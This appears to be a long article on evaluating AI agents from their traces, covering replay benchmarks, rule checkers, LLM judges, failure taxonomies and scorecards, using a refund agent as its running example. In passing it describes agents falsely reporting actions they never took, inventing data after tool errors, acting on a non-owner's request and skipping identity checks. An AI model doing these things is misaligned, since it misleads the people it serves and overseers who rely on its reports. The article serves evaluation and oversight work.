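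Wrongful failures could distort the ranking of models, since a model that often finds unusual routes could be wrongly failed more often than one that follows the obvious path. The annotators reviewed only one model, and Kamiński and colleagues say they cannot show that the ranking would stay the same under a fairer scorer. If wrongful failures affected all models equally, a company could trust the ranking even if every score were too low.

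### A valid route that the record lacks

Replay is one likely source of these failures. DynamicMCPBench accepts any route in principle, but during replay it can return only results from the recorded run. If an agent makes a call that the explorer never made, the benchmark returns an error for the replay miss. An agent that relies on such a call for a required effect fails the task, even if its plan is sensible.

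For example, if the shop had recorded only the ledger route, an agent that called `get_account` would receive an error. It could still pass by switching to `get_order` and `list_payments`, because the scorer tolerates extra calls. An agent that apologized to the customer and stopped would fail.

Even when a task lists interchangeable tools, replay accepts only those that the reference run used. The recorded calls in the share-price example include `download` but not `get_price_history`, so an agent that chose `get_price_history` would apparently receive an error, although the paper presents the two as equally acceptable. Only 15.5% of the tool effects in the collection list an alternative.

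Replay returns a recorded result if the new call's arguments are similar enough to those of the recorded call, with a threshold of 0.75. This helps when two agents phrase a search slightly differently, but it can also match calls that should remain separate. For example, the order numbers 1042 and 1043 score exactly 0.75 on the text-similarity measure that the system uses as a fallback. A task could still catch this error if its required arguments include the order number.

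Kamiński and colleagues accept the loss of valid routes to compare models fairly. If agents used the live servers, a model's score would depend partly on the day it was tested. To measure this effect, they repeated 246 recorded runs against the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the same result as before and almost all the others returned a different one. Only 0.4% had clearly broken because an interface had changed or data had disappeared, though another 320 calls failed for reasons they could not determine.

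The rate of change also depended on the subject. Developer tools gave the same result in 90% of calls, compared with 19% to 25% for scientific sources and government statistics. With live scoring, a model could do worse just because its tasks involved data that changes quickly.

These figures probably overstate how many tasks would break. A task that requires a call to `get_earnings` for the latest quarter still works when the company publishes new earnings, because the tool effect depends on the call and its arguments, but a task that requires a particular number in the result would fail. Live scoring would also require the servers to be available, and agents could change real data unless each server had a sandbox.

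Replay is better for comparing two models or two versions of a harness, as long as someone reads the failures caused by replay misses. A live sandbox is better for finding out whether an agent can solve a task by any means. A team could also record several successful runs of the same task so that replay accepts more routes. Recording both the ledger route and the account route for the refund would remove the wrongful failure, although a third route would still cause a miss.

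### Faults that leave the right result

Many benchmarks avoid the problem of different routes by checking only how the run ended. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (another word for the trace) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the refund example, checking the database would catch the empty promise and the double payment. But it would pass an agent that paid $80 without reading the ledger, because in this case there was no earlier refund.

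Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that scores stored traces against rules found in the agent's own instructions. A language model reads the system prompt and the tool descriptions and writes lists of rules. The rules cover what the agent may say, the order of its actions, tool sequences that the prompt forbids, and valid arguments. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for each task. A set of LLM judges then compares the trace with each list and gives a score $S_i$ from 0 to 100. The overall score is

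$$S=\min\left(\min_{c\in C}S_c,\ \frac{\sum_i w_iS_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each score and $C$ is the set of scores that the tool treats as critical. An agent therefore can't make up for a critical failure by doing well on everything else.

Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to check 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The traces came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. AgentPex found at least one broken rule in 48 of the 58 Claude traces with a perfect τ²-bench score.

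Many of the violations behind that proportion were minor. Of the 723 violations in the Claude traces, 449 broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Breaking it has little effect on most customers. In one trace, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flights but lost points for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which AgentPex classified as a subjective comment. It also lost points for not checking the bookings again, a step in the plan that the language model had predicted.

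More seriously, in seven instances o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity, which the other two models never did in this sample. The three models had similar success rates on τ²-bench, so a company that looked only at outcomes would have missed the difference. AgentPex's detailed findings are more useful than its overall score, especially because several judges may deduct points for the same mistake.

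*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also derives rules from prompts and tool descriptions, but it builds new tests to provoke violations. Each rule has a starting condition, a user request and a required behavior. A rule for the refund case might read "Given an order that belongs to another customer, when the user asks for a refund, then the agent must not pay." The system sets up a database that meets the condition, has a simulated user make the request, and checks the messages, tool calls and database changes against the required behavior.

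The researchers tested airline, shop and telephone agents from τ²-bench with two models. Out of 551 rules, they found violations of 89 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. They left out the rule against combining a message with a tool call. The agents broke it whichever rule a test targeted, so counting it would have added the same violation to the results of every testing system in the comparison.

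Quan and colleagues found that in about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule, the violation could not be detected from the final database alone.

| Final database in runs with a violation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% | 37% |
| Changed to a state that a correct run could also produce | 18% | 22% |
| Changed to a state that no correct run could produce | 40% | 41% |

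The agent left the database untouched in only about two-fifths of these runs. In another fifth, it made a change that would have been fine in other circumstances. In one example, Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds it and charges Bob's card. The database looks just as it would if Bob had asked, so only the trace shows that the request came from Alice.

The 60% figure is based on violations that AgenTest deliberately provoked, so it does not measure how often mistakes in ordinary use leave the database looking plausible. With a cooperative simulated user, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 rules. The other violations occurred when the simulated user withheld information, made false claims or otherwise made the task harder. Still, the result is a strong argument for checking the trace as well as the final state when an agent can spend money or alter someone else's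 data.

The rules also need checking. Human reviewers judged 88% of the 551 rules correct, and 81% of those that the language model had inferred from general knowledge of the business. The incorrect rules included a ban on deliveries to post-office boxes, which no instruction supported. But about half of the rules that DeepSeek violated, and over a third of those that Qwen violated, appeared nowhere in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. One was the rule that only the owner may change a reservation. AgentPex, which tries to extract only explicit rules from the prompt, would probably miss these. A developer can use a model to suggest implicit rules but should read them before they become tests.

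### When a language model has to judge

Code can check which tools the agent called, with which arguments and in what order. It can also compare account numbers and add up refunds. An LLM judge is useful when the verdict depends on the meaning of a sentence, such as whether "fine, whatever" counts as consent to a refund, or whether the agent misled the customer about a delay. In AgenTest's runs with a cooperative user, code handled 492 of 579 checks.

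For the rest, AgenTest limits what the judge can decide by fixing the questions before the run starts and requiring the judge to support each answer with quotations from the trace. Code then checks that the quotations are genuine, and AgenTest leaves the question undecided if they are not. On the DeepSeek runs, the combined verdicts of code and judge agreed with human reviewers 97.6% of the time. The reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations AgenTest reported, or 83%.

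By the same count, reviewers confirmed 46.5% of the violations reported by IntellAgent, a rival system that uses an LLM judge. Code can also be wrong. The reviewers confirmed only 16 of 281 reports from MANTRA, which applies fixed checks to the sequence of tool calls. But AgenTest's developers reviewed the reports themselves, and they excluded some of MANTRA's because its test set-up tells agents not to ask for confirmation. The comparison is better evidence for carefully using code and judges together than for which system is best.

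A judge can't always correct a rule that is too strict. DynamicMCPBench has an optional judge that can change a failed tool effect to a pass if the agent achieved the same thing another way. Kamiński and colleagues left it off for all their published results. When they tried four judge models on 4,500 failed effects, the judges overturned only about 5% to 6% of them. This may be partly because a call missing from the record returns an error, so the trace contains no successful alternative for the judge to accept.

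In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers, so the results apply only indirectly to grading a single trace. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. So a judge that predicts human preferences well may still be poor at identifying the correct answer.

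The study's most useful finding for replay tests is that a judge can be both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts, but it favored answers in a particular position more strongly than any other judge did. A judge of single traces could have a similar fixed bias, such as passing every run that ends with a confident message. Repeating the judgment would then give the same wrong verdict each time.

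Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on the raw rate of agreement with people. If 90 of 100 runs are correct, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. They report that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.85 on MT-Bench and a kappa of 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one-third. However, that level of chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out cases that people rated as ties, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

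A team can test its own judge on traces that people have already labelled, including enough failures to show whether the judge catches them. Sharma and colleagues checked 15 verdicts from one of AgentPex's judges and found that all 13 reported violations were real. The judge had cleared only the other two traces, so the check provides almost no evidence of how many violations it missed. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes an open-source library that generates such tests for a given judge, including judges of agent runs, and lets a person accept, edit or reject each test before use. The judge's instructions and scoring guide need testing along with the model, since changing any of them can change the verdict on the same trace.

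## What a trace shows a reviewer

A developer can't tell from a verdict of "fail" what to repair. A reviewer has to read the trace, find what went wrong and decide whether the record supports that diagnosis. This is easier when the benchmark keeps more than the trace. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) links each run to the source data, the task built from that data, the agent's tool calls and the result of every check.

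### From a sensor reading to a score

The benchmark's tasks come from telemetry, the measurements that sensors in buildings record over months or years. A program called the compiler picks a measurement and builds a conversation around it. In one task, a simulated building operator asks for the air pressure reading in Zone 005 without giving a time. The agent should ask for the time, and the operator then gives it as 07:03:23.64 on 3 February 2022. Next, the operator asks what the nearest reading to 07:03 is, whether that week's data are good enough to use, whether to report the reading, and which sensor it came from.

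The compiler computes the correct answers with the same kind of read-only tools that the agent will use. No language model writes the answers or scores the runs. In one task, the reading is 12.9457, taken 23.64 seconds after 07:03. The sensor usually records every ten minutes, and the rules allow a reading up to half that interval away, so the agent should report it. The release has 532 tasks from a collection of building data (89 for testing) and 204 from a district heating system (41 for testing).

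Kim and Lee guarantee that other people can repeat three operations:

| Operation | Starting point | What it reproduces | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection replay | Frozen source data and selection rules | The same tasks in the same order | The data or selection rules changed |
| Artifact replay | Selected tasks and source data | The conversations, correct answers and checks | The code that builds tasks changed |
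| Trajectory rescoring | Stored traces and checks | The same scores | The scorer changed |

They built the benchmark twice from the raw data, and both builds matched the released files byte for byte. A compiler with a bug would also produce identical files each time, so they wrote separate code to recalculate the answers from the raw readings. Its answers matched the benchmark's on all 261 records they checked across the 89 building test tasks. But this code used the same index to find each sensor's data, so it could not detect a sensor that the index assigned to the wrong room. Neither the builds nor the recalculation calls a model, so they don't show whether an agent would behave the same way again.

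Rescoring is probably the operation most teams will use most often, because it lets them correct a scorer without paying for new runs. Suppose the refund shop adds a rule that the agent must read the payment ledger before paying. Its old traces list the tool calls in order, so the shop can apply the rule to last month's runs. But it can't apply a rule about response times if the recorder didn't store them.

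The task must also stay the same, because an agent that answered an old question correctly shouldn't lose marks for failing to answer a new one. When Kim and Lee regenerated the heating tasks, 44 of the 204 changed in their dialogue, checks or tool calls, and they treat the regenerated set as a new revision. A team that rescores old traces needs to record which revision of the task and scorer it used.

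### A right answer about the wrong sensor

In one of the benchmark's failed runs, a GPT model ranked sensors for March. The operator then switched to February and asked about data quality for that month's highest-ranked sensor.

| Step | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| Rank the sensors for March | Sensor 1d68… comes first |
| Rank the sensors for February | Sensor 6b84… comes first |
| Check the quality of the February winner's data | The agent checks sensor 1d68… |
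| Give the final answer | The answer passes the final-answer check |

The agent checked the March winner by mistake. A reviewer can see this by comparing the result of the second ranking with the argument of the quality check. Kim and Lee made the same comparison in 81 runs that had two rankings followed by a quality check. The sensors matched in all 41 runs that passed overall and differed in 28 of the 40 that failed.

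They tested GPT, Gemini and Opus models three times on each test task and analysed 216 failed runs. Of these, 123 had passed the final-answer check. The final-answer check found everything that had gone wrong in only 14 runs. In the other 202, the linked records revealed further failed obligations, meaning things that the task required the agent to do. For example, 64 runs left out required parts of the interaction, 43 used the wrong sensor, and 23 failed to carry information forward from an earlier step. (The paper's results by model add up to 222 failures, but six more would barely change the proportions.)

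The figure of 202 is high partly because of how the 216 runs were selected. A run that passed the final-answer check was included only if it had failed something else, which accounts for 123 of the 202. The other 79 are more informative. They are among the 93 runs with a wrong final answer, and a developer who fixed only that answer would have missed their other failures.

It is harder to judge how much the extra failures matter. Two reviewers read 87 runs, including 31 that the scorer had failed, and both judged the answers acceptable in 30 of those 31. One reviewer left undecided whether 85 of the runs met all the task's requirements, while the other checked fewer items and accepted 86, so the reviewers didn't independently confirm the scorer's failures. Checking the wrong sensor is clearly a mistake, but some failures are milder, such as omitting a follow-up about evidence after making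 the right decision.

Tool records help even when everyone agrees on the verdict. Kim and Lee searched 1,111 scored runs for details of what the agent had done:

| Detail | In the final answer | In any message from the agent | In the tool records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor used in a quality check | 106 of 1,103 | 402 | 1,103 |
| Time window of a quality check | 0 of 1,103 | 0 | 1,103 |
| Value returned by a lookup | 391 of 774 | 488 | 774 |
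| Time of the returned reading | 23 of 774 | 76 | 774 |

The search required an exact match, so it would have missed a sensor that the agent described in words. This makes the messages look less informative than they are. Even so, a reviewer with only the messages would often have to guess which sensor or period the agent had used.

The tool records usually show which sensor an answer relies on, but not which call supplied each piece of evidence. If an agent looked up the same sensor twice and got different values, a reviewer might not know which one the agent used.

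### Naming the failure

A team with hundreds of failed runs needs a set of categories to count them and decide what to fix first. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a set of 14 failure modes for systems in which several agents work together. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also covers single agents and adds technical faults, such as rate limits and missing login details. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derived the nine categories in *AGENTRX* by reading failed runs and grouping similar mistakes until new runs showed no new kinds of mistake.

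These schemes give different descriptions of the double refund:

| Scheme | Closest label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | A failure of verification | No step checked for earlier payments, but the shop has only one agent |
| TRAIL | Tool output misinterpretation | The model read the record correctly, but the record was out of date |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output | It fits if the model should have noticed the time on the record |

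The labels also suggest different repairs. "Verification" suggests checking the payment ledger, while "misinterpretation" suggests changing the prompt or the model. Neither points to the order service's old copy. Labels help sort failures, but a developer still needs an assertion about total refunds to test a repair.

A scheme is reliable only if different people apply it in the same way. Deshpande and colleagues used four annotators experienced in software engineering and debugging. The researchers measured agreement on a separate set of 63 traces and describe it as high. This agreement supports their labels for individual errors, but it doesn't show that annotators would agree on which error caused a run to fail.

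TRAIL has 148 traces containing 841 errors, about six per trace. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions account for 42% of the errors. That share may be high partly because the researchers gave their coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. Faults in outside systems were rare but often harder to recover from. A team that fixes the most common category first could therefore spend its time on minor mistakes.

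Labelling a trace took a person 30 to 40 minutes, so Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether language models could do it. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on web research traces and 5.0% on programming traces for correctly identifying both the location and category of errors, though these scores are now mainly of historical interest. Many traces were too long for the models to read in full. The web research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million.

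### Which step caused the failure?

When a trace contains several errors, a reviewer has to decide which one caused the failure. Barke and colleagues look for the critical failure, defined as the first error from which the agent does not recover. In one run from a shop benchmark, the agent discussed products at step 3 without verifying the customer's identity, then miscounted the available T-shirts at step 7. The agent did verify the customer before giving out personal information, but it never corrected the count, so the annotators chose step 7.

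People can disagree about which step in a failed run is the critical one. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 runs from Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, and their critical step matched the original label in only 16. Part of the difference comes from how "critical step" is defined. In one run, a web-browsing agent failed to open some documents, and the original annotators blamed its third step. Barke and colleagues blamed step 33, because another agent took over the search and then tried to read a file that didn't exist.

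Their annotators needed about 43 hours for 115 failed runs. AgentRx automates the search:

1. Convert logs from different agents into a common format.
2. Have a language model write constraints from the tool descriptions, any company policy and the trace itself.
3. Check each constraint at every step where it applies, using code or a language model.
4. Give the violations and their evidence to an LLM judge, which picks the critical step and a category.

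Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which determines whether the constraint applies at step $k$, and an assertion $\Phi_C$, which tests it. The violations form a log:

$$V=\{(k,C,e) : G_C(k)=1 \text{ and } \Phi_C(k)=\text{violated}\}$$

where $e$ is the evidence. For a miscount like the one above, the guard could select steps in which the agent reports a number of T-shirts, and the assertion would recount them from the tool's response. The log saves a reviewer from taking the judge's word for it, since anyone can look up the response and count.

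Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports gains of 23.6 percentage points in finding the critical step and 22.9 in naming the cause. The main results table in the February 2026 paper shows no gains that large. The next table compares the best AgentRx version for each set of runs with a judge that lacks AgentRx's aids.

| Runs | Correct step, baseline | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, baseline | Correct category, AgentRx |
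|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant (29) | 32.2% | 54.0% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Incident response (42) | 80.9% | 83.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Web and file tasks (44) | 31.8% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Web and file tasks of at most 50 steps (27) | 42.0% | 46.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% |

AgentRx clearly helped on the shop runs, with gains of up to 21.8 points for the step and 14.9 for the category. It made little difference elsewhere. The incident runs have a median of three steps, so even a guess would often be right. On the full set of web and file tasks, adding the violation log to the baseline judge lowered its accuracy in finding the step from 31.8% to 25.0%, perhaps because some of the violations were false alarms.

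The AgentRx columns also overstate how well the method would work on a new agent, because they show the best version's results and a developer wouldn't know in advance which version to use. The best version differed between sets and, for incident response, between the two measures. The 83.3%, for example, came from giving the judge a checklist of failure categories but no violations. On the shop runs, though, the best version picked a step within five of the right one 83.9% of the time, which would save a reviewer a lot of reading.

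### Changing a step and running it again

AgentRx's judge looks for a step whose correction would plausibly have changed the outcome, but it doesn't test the correction. In an intervention, a developer does so by editing the suspected step, running the agent from there and comparing the results. *DoVer* (2025) and *REFLECT* (2026) describe methods of this kind, and VERSE uses one too.

In the refund run, a developer who suspects the stale order record could change it to show the $80 refund and let a live model continue. As with AgentCheck's mitigations, the developer needs repeated runs with and without the edit. The effect of editing step $k$ is

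$$\Delta_k = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } k \text{ edited}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } k \text{ unchanged})$$

If the agent behaves correctly in 19 of 20 runs with the corrected record and 7 of 20 with the stale one, correcting the record raises the rate of correct behavior by an estimated 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. A developer who ran the agent only with the corrected record might credit the correction with all 19 successes.

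Interventions rarely identify a single cause. Replacing the payment request at step 3 with a call to `list_payments` would probably also prevent the double refund. If both edits work, the choice between repairing the order service and changing the agent depends on what each change would cost and which other failures it would prevent.

An edit can also make the problem too easy. If the developer writes "this customer has already been paid" into the model's instructions, almost any model will refuse, whatever caused the original failure. A fairer edit changes one value to something the system could realistically have produced, such as an up-to-date order record. As with any restart partway through a run, the developer must first restore files and databases.

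### Before, during and after a run

Reviewers would prefer to catch a failure before it causes harm. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what automatic methods can detect before a run, from the agent's task and permissions; during it, from the trace so far; and afterwards, from the complete trace. A weak result can come from a poor method or a lack of evidence, so the paper compares each score with that of a trivial method.

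| Stage | Question | Measure | Trivial method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Which permissions does the agent not need? | F1 | 0.601 | 0.695 |
| During | Will this programming run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.818 |
| During | Will this customer service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.645 |
| After | Did this programming run fail? | AUC | 0.483 | 0.850 |
| After | Did this customer service run fail? | AUC | 0.498 | 0.665 |
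| After | Which step was at fault? | Share correct | 0.119 | 0.452 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores about 0.5. The scores for the "during" stage are averages over four points in the run. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged permissions that really are unnecessary) with recall (the share of unnecessary permissions that the method flags):

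$$F_1=\frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Flagging every permission gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, so the F1 is 0.601. The best method, an LLM judge, is only modestly better. A permission check could still be useful for the refund agent, for instance if the agent had access to a tool for deleting customer accounts. But the check would not prevent the double payment, because the agent needs `issue_refund`.

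One of the six sources of permission data always listed the necessary tool first. A simple rule that flagged everything after the first tool therefore found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues discovered this flaw themselves and report each source separately. No method did better than flagging everything in another source, according to CatchBench's project page.

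How well a method can predict failure during a run depends heavily on the type of task. A quarter of the way through a programming run, a method that used the links between steps had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for one that used only the run's size and event counts. In customer service runs, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace. A shop could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a person, but it would miss many failures or interrupt many good runs.

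The scores for completed programming runs also need careful interpretation, because a run's length helps predict failure. Adding information about the links between steps seemed to raise AUC by 0.147, but the change was −0.005 when the researchers allowed for a more flexible relationship between length and failure. The highest score, 0.850, came from a single random seed, and its advantage disappeared in a comparison of runs with the same number of steps. For customer service, the gain from the links was smaller but persisted, at about 0.045.

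Eleven language models each read 126 failed runs from Who&When to find the faulty step. GPT-5.5 chose the step that human annotators had blamed in 45.2% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 42.1%, a difference of four runs. Ranking steps by their position was right 15.9% of the time. The models did much better with three guesses, and DeepSeek-R1 included the right step in 75.4% of runs. A reviewer could therefore use a model to suggest a few places to start reading. The figures aren't comparable with those from TRAIL, where models must find and categorize every error, and any doubts about the human labels also apply to these figures.

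Zhao and colleagues also planted stale reads in 82 successful programming runs by changing which earlier event a step depended on. This would have been a good test for faults like the stale order record, but the edits broke a regular pattern in the data, and a simple rule that looked for the break found every planted fault. The researchers therefore don't treat these results as evidence of how well the methods would detect real stale reads.

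### What the trace leaves out

A complete trace of the tool calls may still omit some of what happened. If `issue_refund` also sends the customer a voucher, the trace may contain only the response "accepted". A coding agent may run a script whose network requests never reach the recorder. Reviewers can look for missing actions by comparing the trace with records that the agent's developers don't control, such as the payment provider's ledger. Two payments in the ledger and one in the trace would show that the trace is missing a payment.

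Whole runs can be missing too. Kim and Lee list 1,170 planned trials and 1,125 completed traces, so a reader can see that 45 trials produced no completed trace. If a team published only the traces it kept, nobody could tell whether it had discarded some because the agent did badly.

The model's reasons are harder to recover. A trace may include the model's explanation of its choice, but that explanation is another output of the model and may omit something that influenced the decision. Suppose the model writes that it will pay a refund because the order shows no earlier one. It might have paid even if there had been one, because the customer was angry. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

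An intervention can test the explanation. The developer changes the order record to show the refund and leaves the customer's message unchanged. If the model still pays, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If it stops paying, the record influenced the decision, although other things may have too.

### Has anyone changed the record?

The company that runs an agent usually also stores its traces, and it may have reasons to alter them after an accident. In the refund run, someone could edit the order record at step 2 to show the earlier refund. The edited trace would look normal, but it would shift the blame from the order service to the model.

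A hash, the short fingerprint that replay tools use to match calls, can reveal the change. For a sequence of events $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, a recorder can include each hash in the calculation of the next:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. Editing step 2 changes $h_2$ and every later hash. But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate them all, so a reviewer needs a copy of the final hash from somewhere else.

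| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hashes | Edited, deleted or reordered events | A full recalculation, or the removal of the last events |
| Digital signature | Changes by anyone without the signing key | Changes by someone who has the key |
| Final hash held by an outside party | Any change after the party received it | Changes made before then |
| Comparison with outside records | Missing or invented actions | Actions that nobody else recorded |

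Kim and Lee provide SHA-256 hashes for their traces and scores so that other researchers can confirm they are analysing the same files. The hashes can't show that a file was accurate when it was hashed, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their review materials don't authenticate every system message sent to the models.

Removing personal data after a run also changes the hash, even when the purpose is legitimate. A recorder that redacts during the run, as Chronicle does, can avoid this by hashing the redacted text. If a reviewer might later need the original, the company can keep an encrypted copy with its own hash and record which redacted trace it belongs to.

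## What a scorecard should report

Most people deciding whether to use an agent will not read hundreds of traces. They need a scorecard, a report on one tested system that lists each case, its verdict, the supporting evidence and the test conditions. A reviewer should be able to use the scorecard to find the trace behind any verdict and judge how widely the verdict applies.

### Six cases for the refund agent

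Suppose the shop repairs its refund agent and tests the new version on six past failures, using recorded tool results and a dummy payment service. The invented scorecard starts with the conditions that all six cases share:

```
date         6 October 2026
agent        refund-agent 2.4, commit 7c1e0b2
model        requested: example-large
             responded: example-large-0915
settings     temperature 0.7, no seed available
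environment  image sha256:91ab...
tools        orders-3.2, payments-1.8
cases        refund-cases, revision 5
scorer       refund-checks 1.3, judge prompt 4
```

The results follow:

| Case | Failure mode | Severity | Verdict | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale order | Acts on a stale tool result | High | Pass | 20, no failures |
| Repeat payment | Pays the same refund twice | High | Pass | 1, no failures |
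| Wrong customer | Uses one customer's details for another | Critical | Fail | 20, 3 failures |
| Empty promise | Reports an action it didn't take | Medium | Provider error | 8 of 20 finished |
| Lookup timeout | Invents data after a tool error | Medium | Not run | 0 |
| Unclear consent | Acts without clear permission | Medium | Unverified | 20 finished |

| Case | What ran live | Trace location | Known gaps |
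|---|---|---|---|
| Stale order | Model | Runs 1–20, step 3 | Developer wrote the ledger response by hand |
| Repeat payment | `issue_refund` | Run 1, step 5 | Covers one amount, $80 |
| Wrong customer | Model | Runs 4, 7 and 15, step 5 | Covers one pair of customers |
| Empty promise | Model | Runs 9–20, step 1 | English messages only |
| Lookup timeout | Nothing | None | Recording predates the new order service |
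| Unclear consent | Model, LLM judge | Runs 1–20, last message | Judge's quotations don't match the traces |

The case name identifies the recording and its checks, which define exactly what the agent had to do. The failure mode helps a reviewer decide which other tasks might go wrong in the same way. Severity is how much harm the failure would cause, regardless of how often it happens. The shop should set severity before the test, because afterwards a team may be tempted to downgrade whatever failed.

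A scorecard should report the verdict and the number of runs, which shows how much evidence supports it. It should also give the place in the trace where a reviewer can check the verdict, even for a pass, because the scorer may have missed a failure.

The column on what ran live shows which part of the system the test exercised. In the repeat payment case, the model's request came from the record, so the pass is evidence only about the payment code. The stale order case tests the model but not the real payment service. The known gaps show what could still go wrong after a pass.

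A scorecard should report the versions of the model and the agent software so that a reviewer can judge whether the results apply to the agent now in use. In *ClawProBench*, Xiao (2026) tested four models with four releases of OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, on 68 office tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed between 15 and 25 tasks on all three attempts, depending on the release. Its overall score varied by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest gap between models on the same release was about 0.041. A scorecard that named only the model would not show these differences between releases, although some of them may be ordinary variation, because Xiao tested each combination only once, with three attempts per task.

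### When a case has no verdict

Three of the shop's six cases have neither passed nor failed. The agent's pass rate would be 83% (five of six) if all three turned out to be passes, 33% if all three turned out to be failures, and 67% if the shop left them out. The status labels prevent a team from choosing whichever number it prefers.

The three cases also need different repairs. The shop can rerun the empty promise case when the model provider's service recovers. The lookup timeout case needs a new recording. A person has to read the traces for the unclear consent case, because the judge supported its answers with quotations that don't appear in them.

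Counting the provider's errors as failures would penalize the agent for another company's outage. But the eight runs that finished aren't enough for a pass, because long conversations may be more likely both to time out and to include false promises by the agent.

ClawProBench reports such conditions for each submission as a whole. Of the 68 entries on its full set of 102 tasks, 45 were clean, 14 were clean after a rerun, and 9 had unresolved execution failures. Xiao found that keeping only the 45 clean entries changed four of the top 15, but not the leader. Keeping the clean reruns as well changed only one of the top 15.

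Reruns need their own label because they can give an agent a second chance. If an agent fails a task 20% of the time and its developers rerun each failure once, the recorded failure rate drops to 4% even though the agent hasn't improved. Xiao's proposed rule allows reruns only when the provider or the harness fails. A team that reruns tasks to improve a low score has to submit the result under a different label.

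A missing result can also appear as a zero. Seven of the 68 entries had no positive score in the published list, and all seven were among those labelled clean. To compare 29 models, Xiao replaced placeholder zeros with scores from the underlying reports. Averaging the published list would have counted those placeholders as complete failures. ClawProBench doesn't use the labels "not run" and "unverified", but a scorecard needs them so that readers don't mistake missing results for failures.

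### What twenty runs can show

Twenty full replays of the double refund all repeat the same event, so they give no evidence of how often a live agent fails.

Live runs do provide this evidence if they are independent. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, its chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{20}$. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with 20 successes at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

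$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

So the agent that passed the stale order case might still fail it up to about 14% of the time. This is a one-sided limit, and a two-sided 95% interval would extend to about 17%. Lower limits require many more runs:

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
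| 2,995 | 0.1% |

In the wrong-customer case, 3 failures in 20 runs give an estimated failure rate of 15%, with a two-sided 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. If a repaired agent failed once in 20 runs, that would be only weak evidence of improvement.

Runs that share a cache may not be independent, because one bad entry can affect them all. If the shop hosts its own model with deterministic inference and a fixed seed, 20 runs from the same recording may produce the same text, which again gives the shop only one observation.

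A success rate per run also looks better than a rate for repeated success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a $0.9^3=0.729$ chance of succeeding three times in a row, or about 73%. This calculation works for one task, but not for the average of a suite. If an agent always passes half of the tasks and never passes the other half, its average is 50%, and it also passes 50% of the tasks three times in a row. Cubing the average would give 12.5%. In general, for $M$ tasks with success rates $p_i$,

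$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^3 \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right)^3$$

The two sides are equal only if every task has the same success rate. The 37 clean entries on ClawProBench's set of 68 tasks show how large the difference can be:

| Measure | Calculated from the average | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | – | 47.3% |
| Success on all three attempts | 10.6% | 28.9% |
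| Success on at least one of three | 85.3% | 66.4% |

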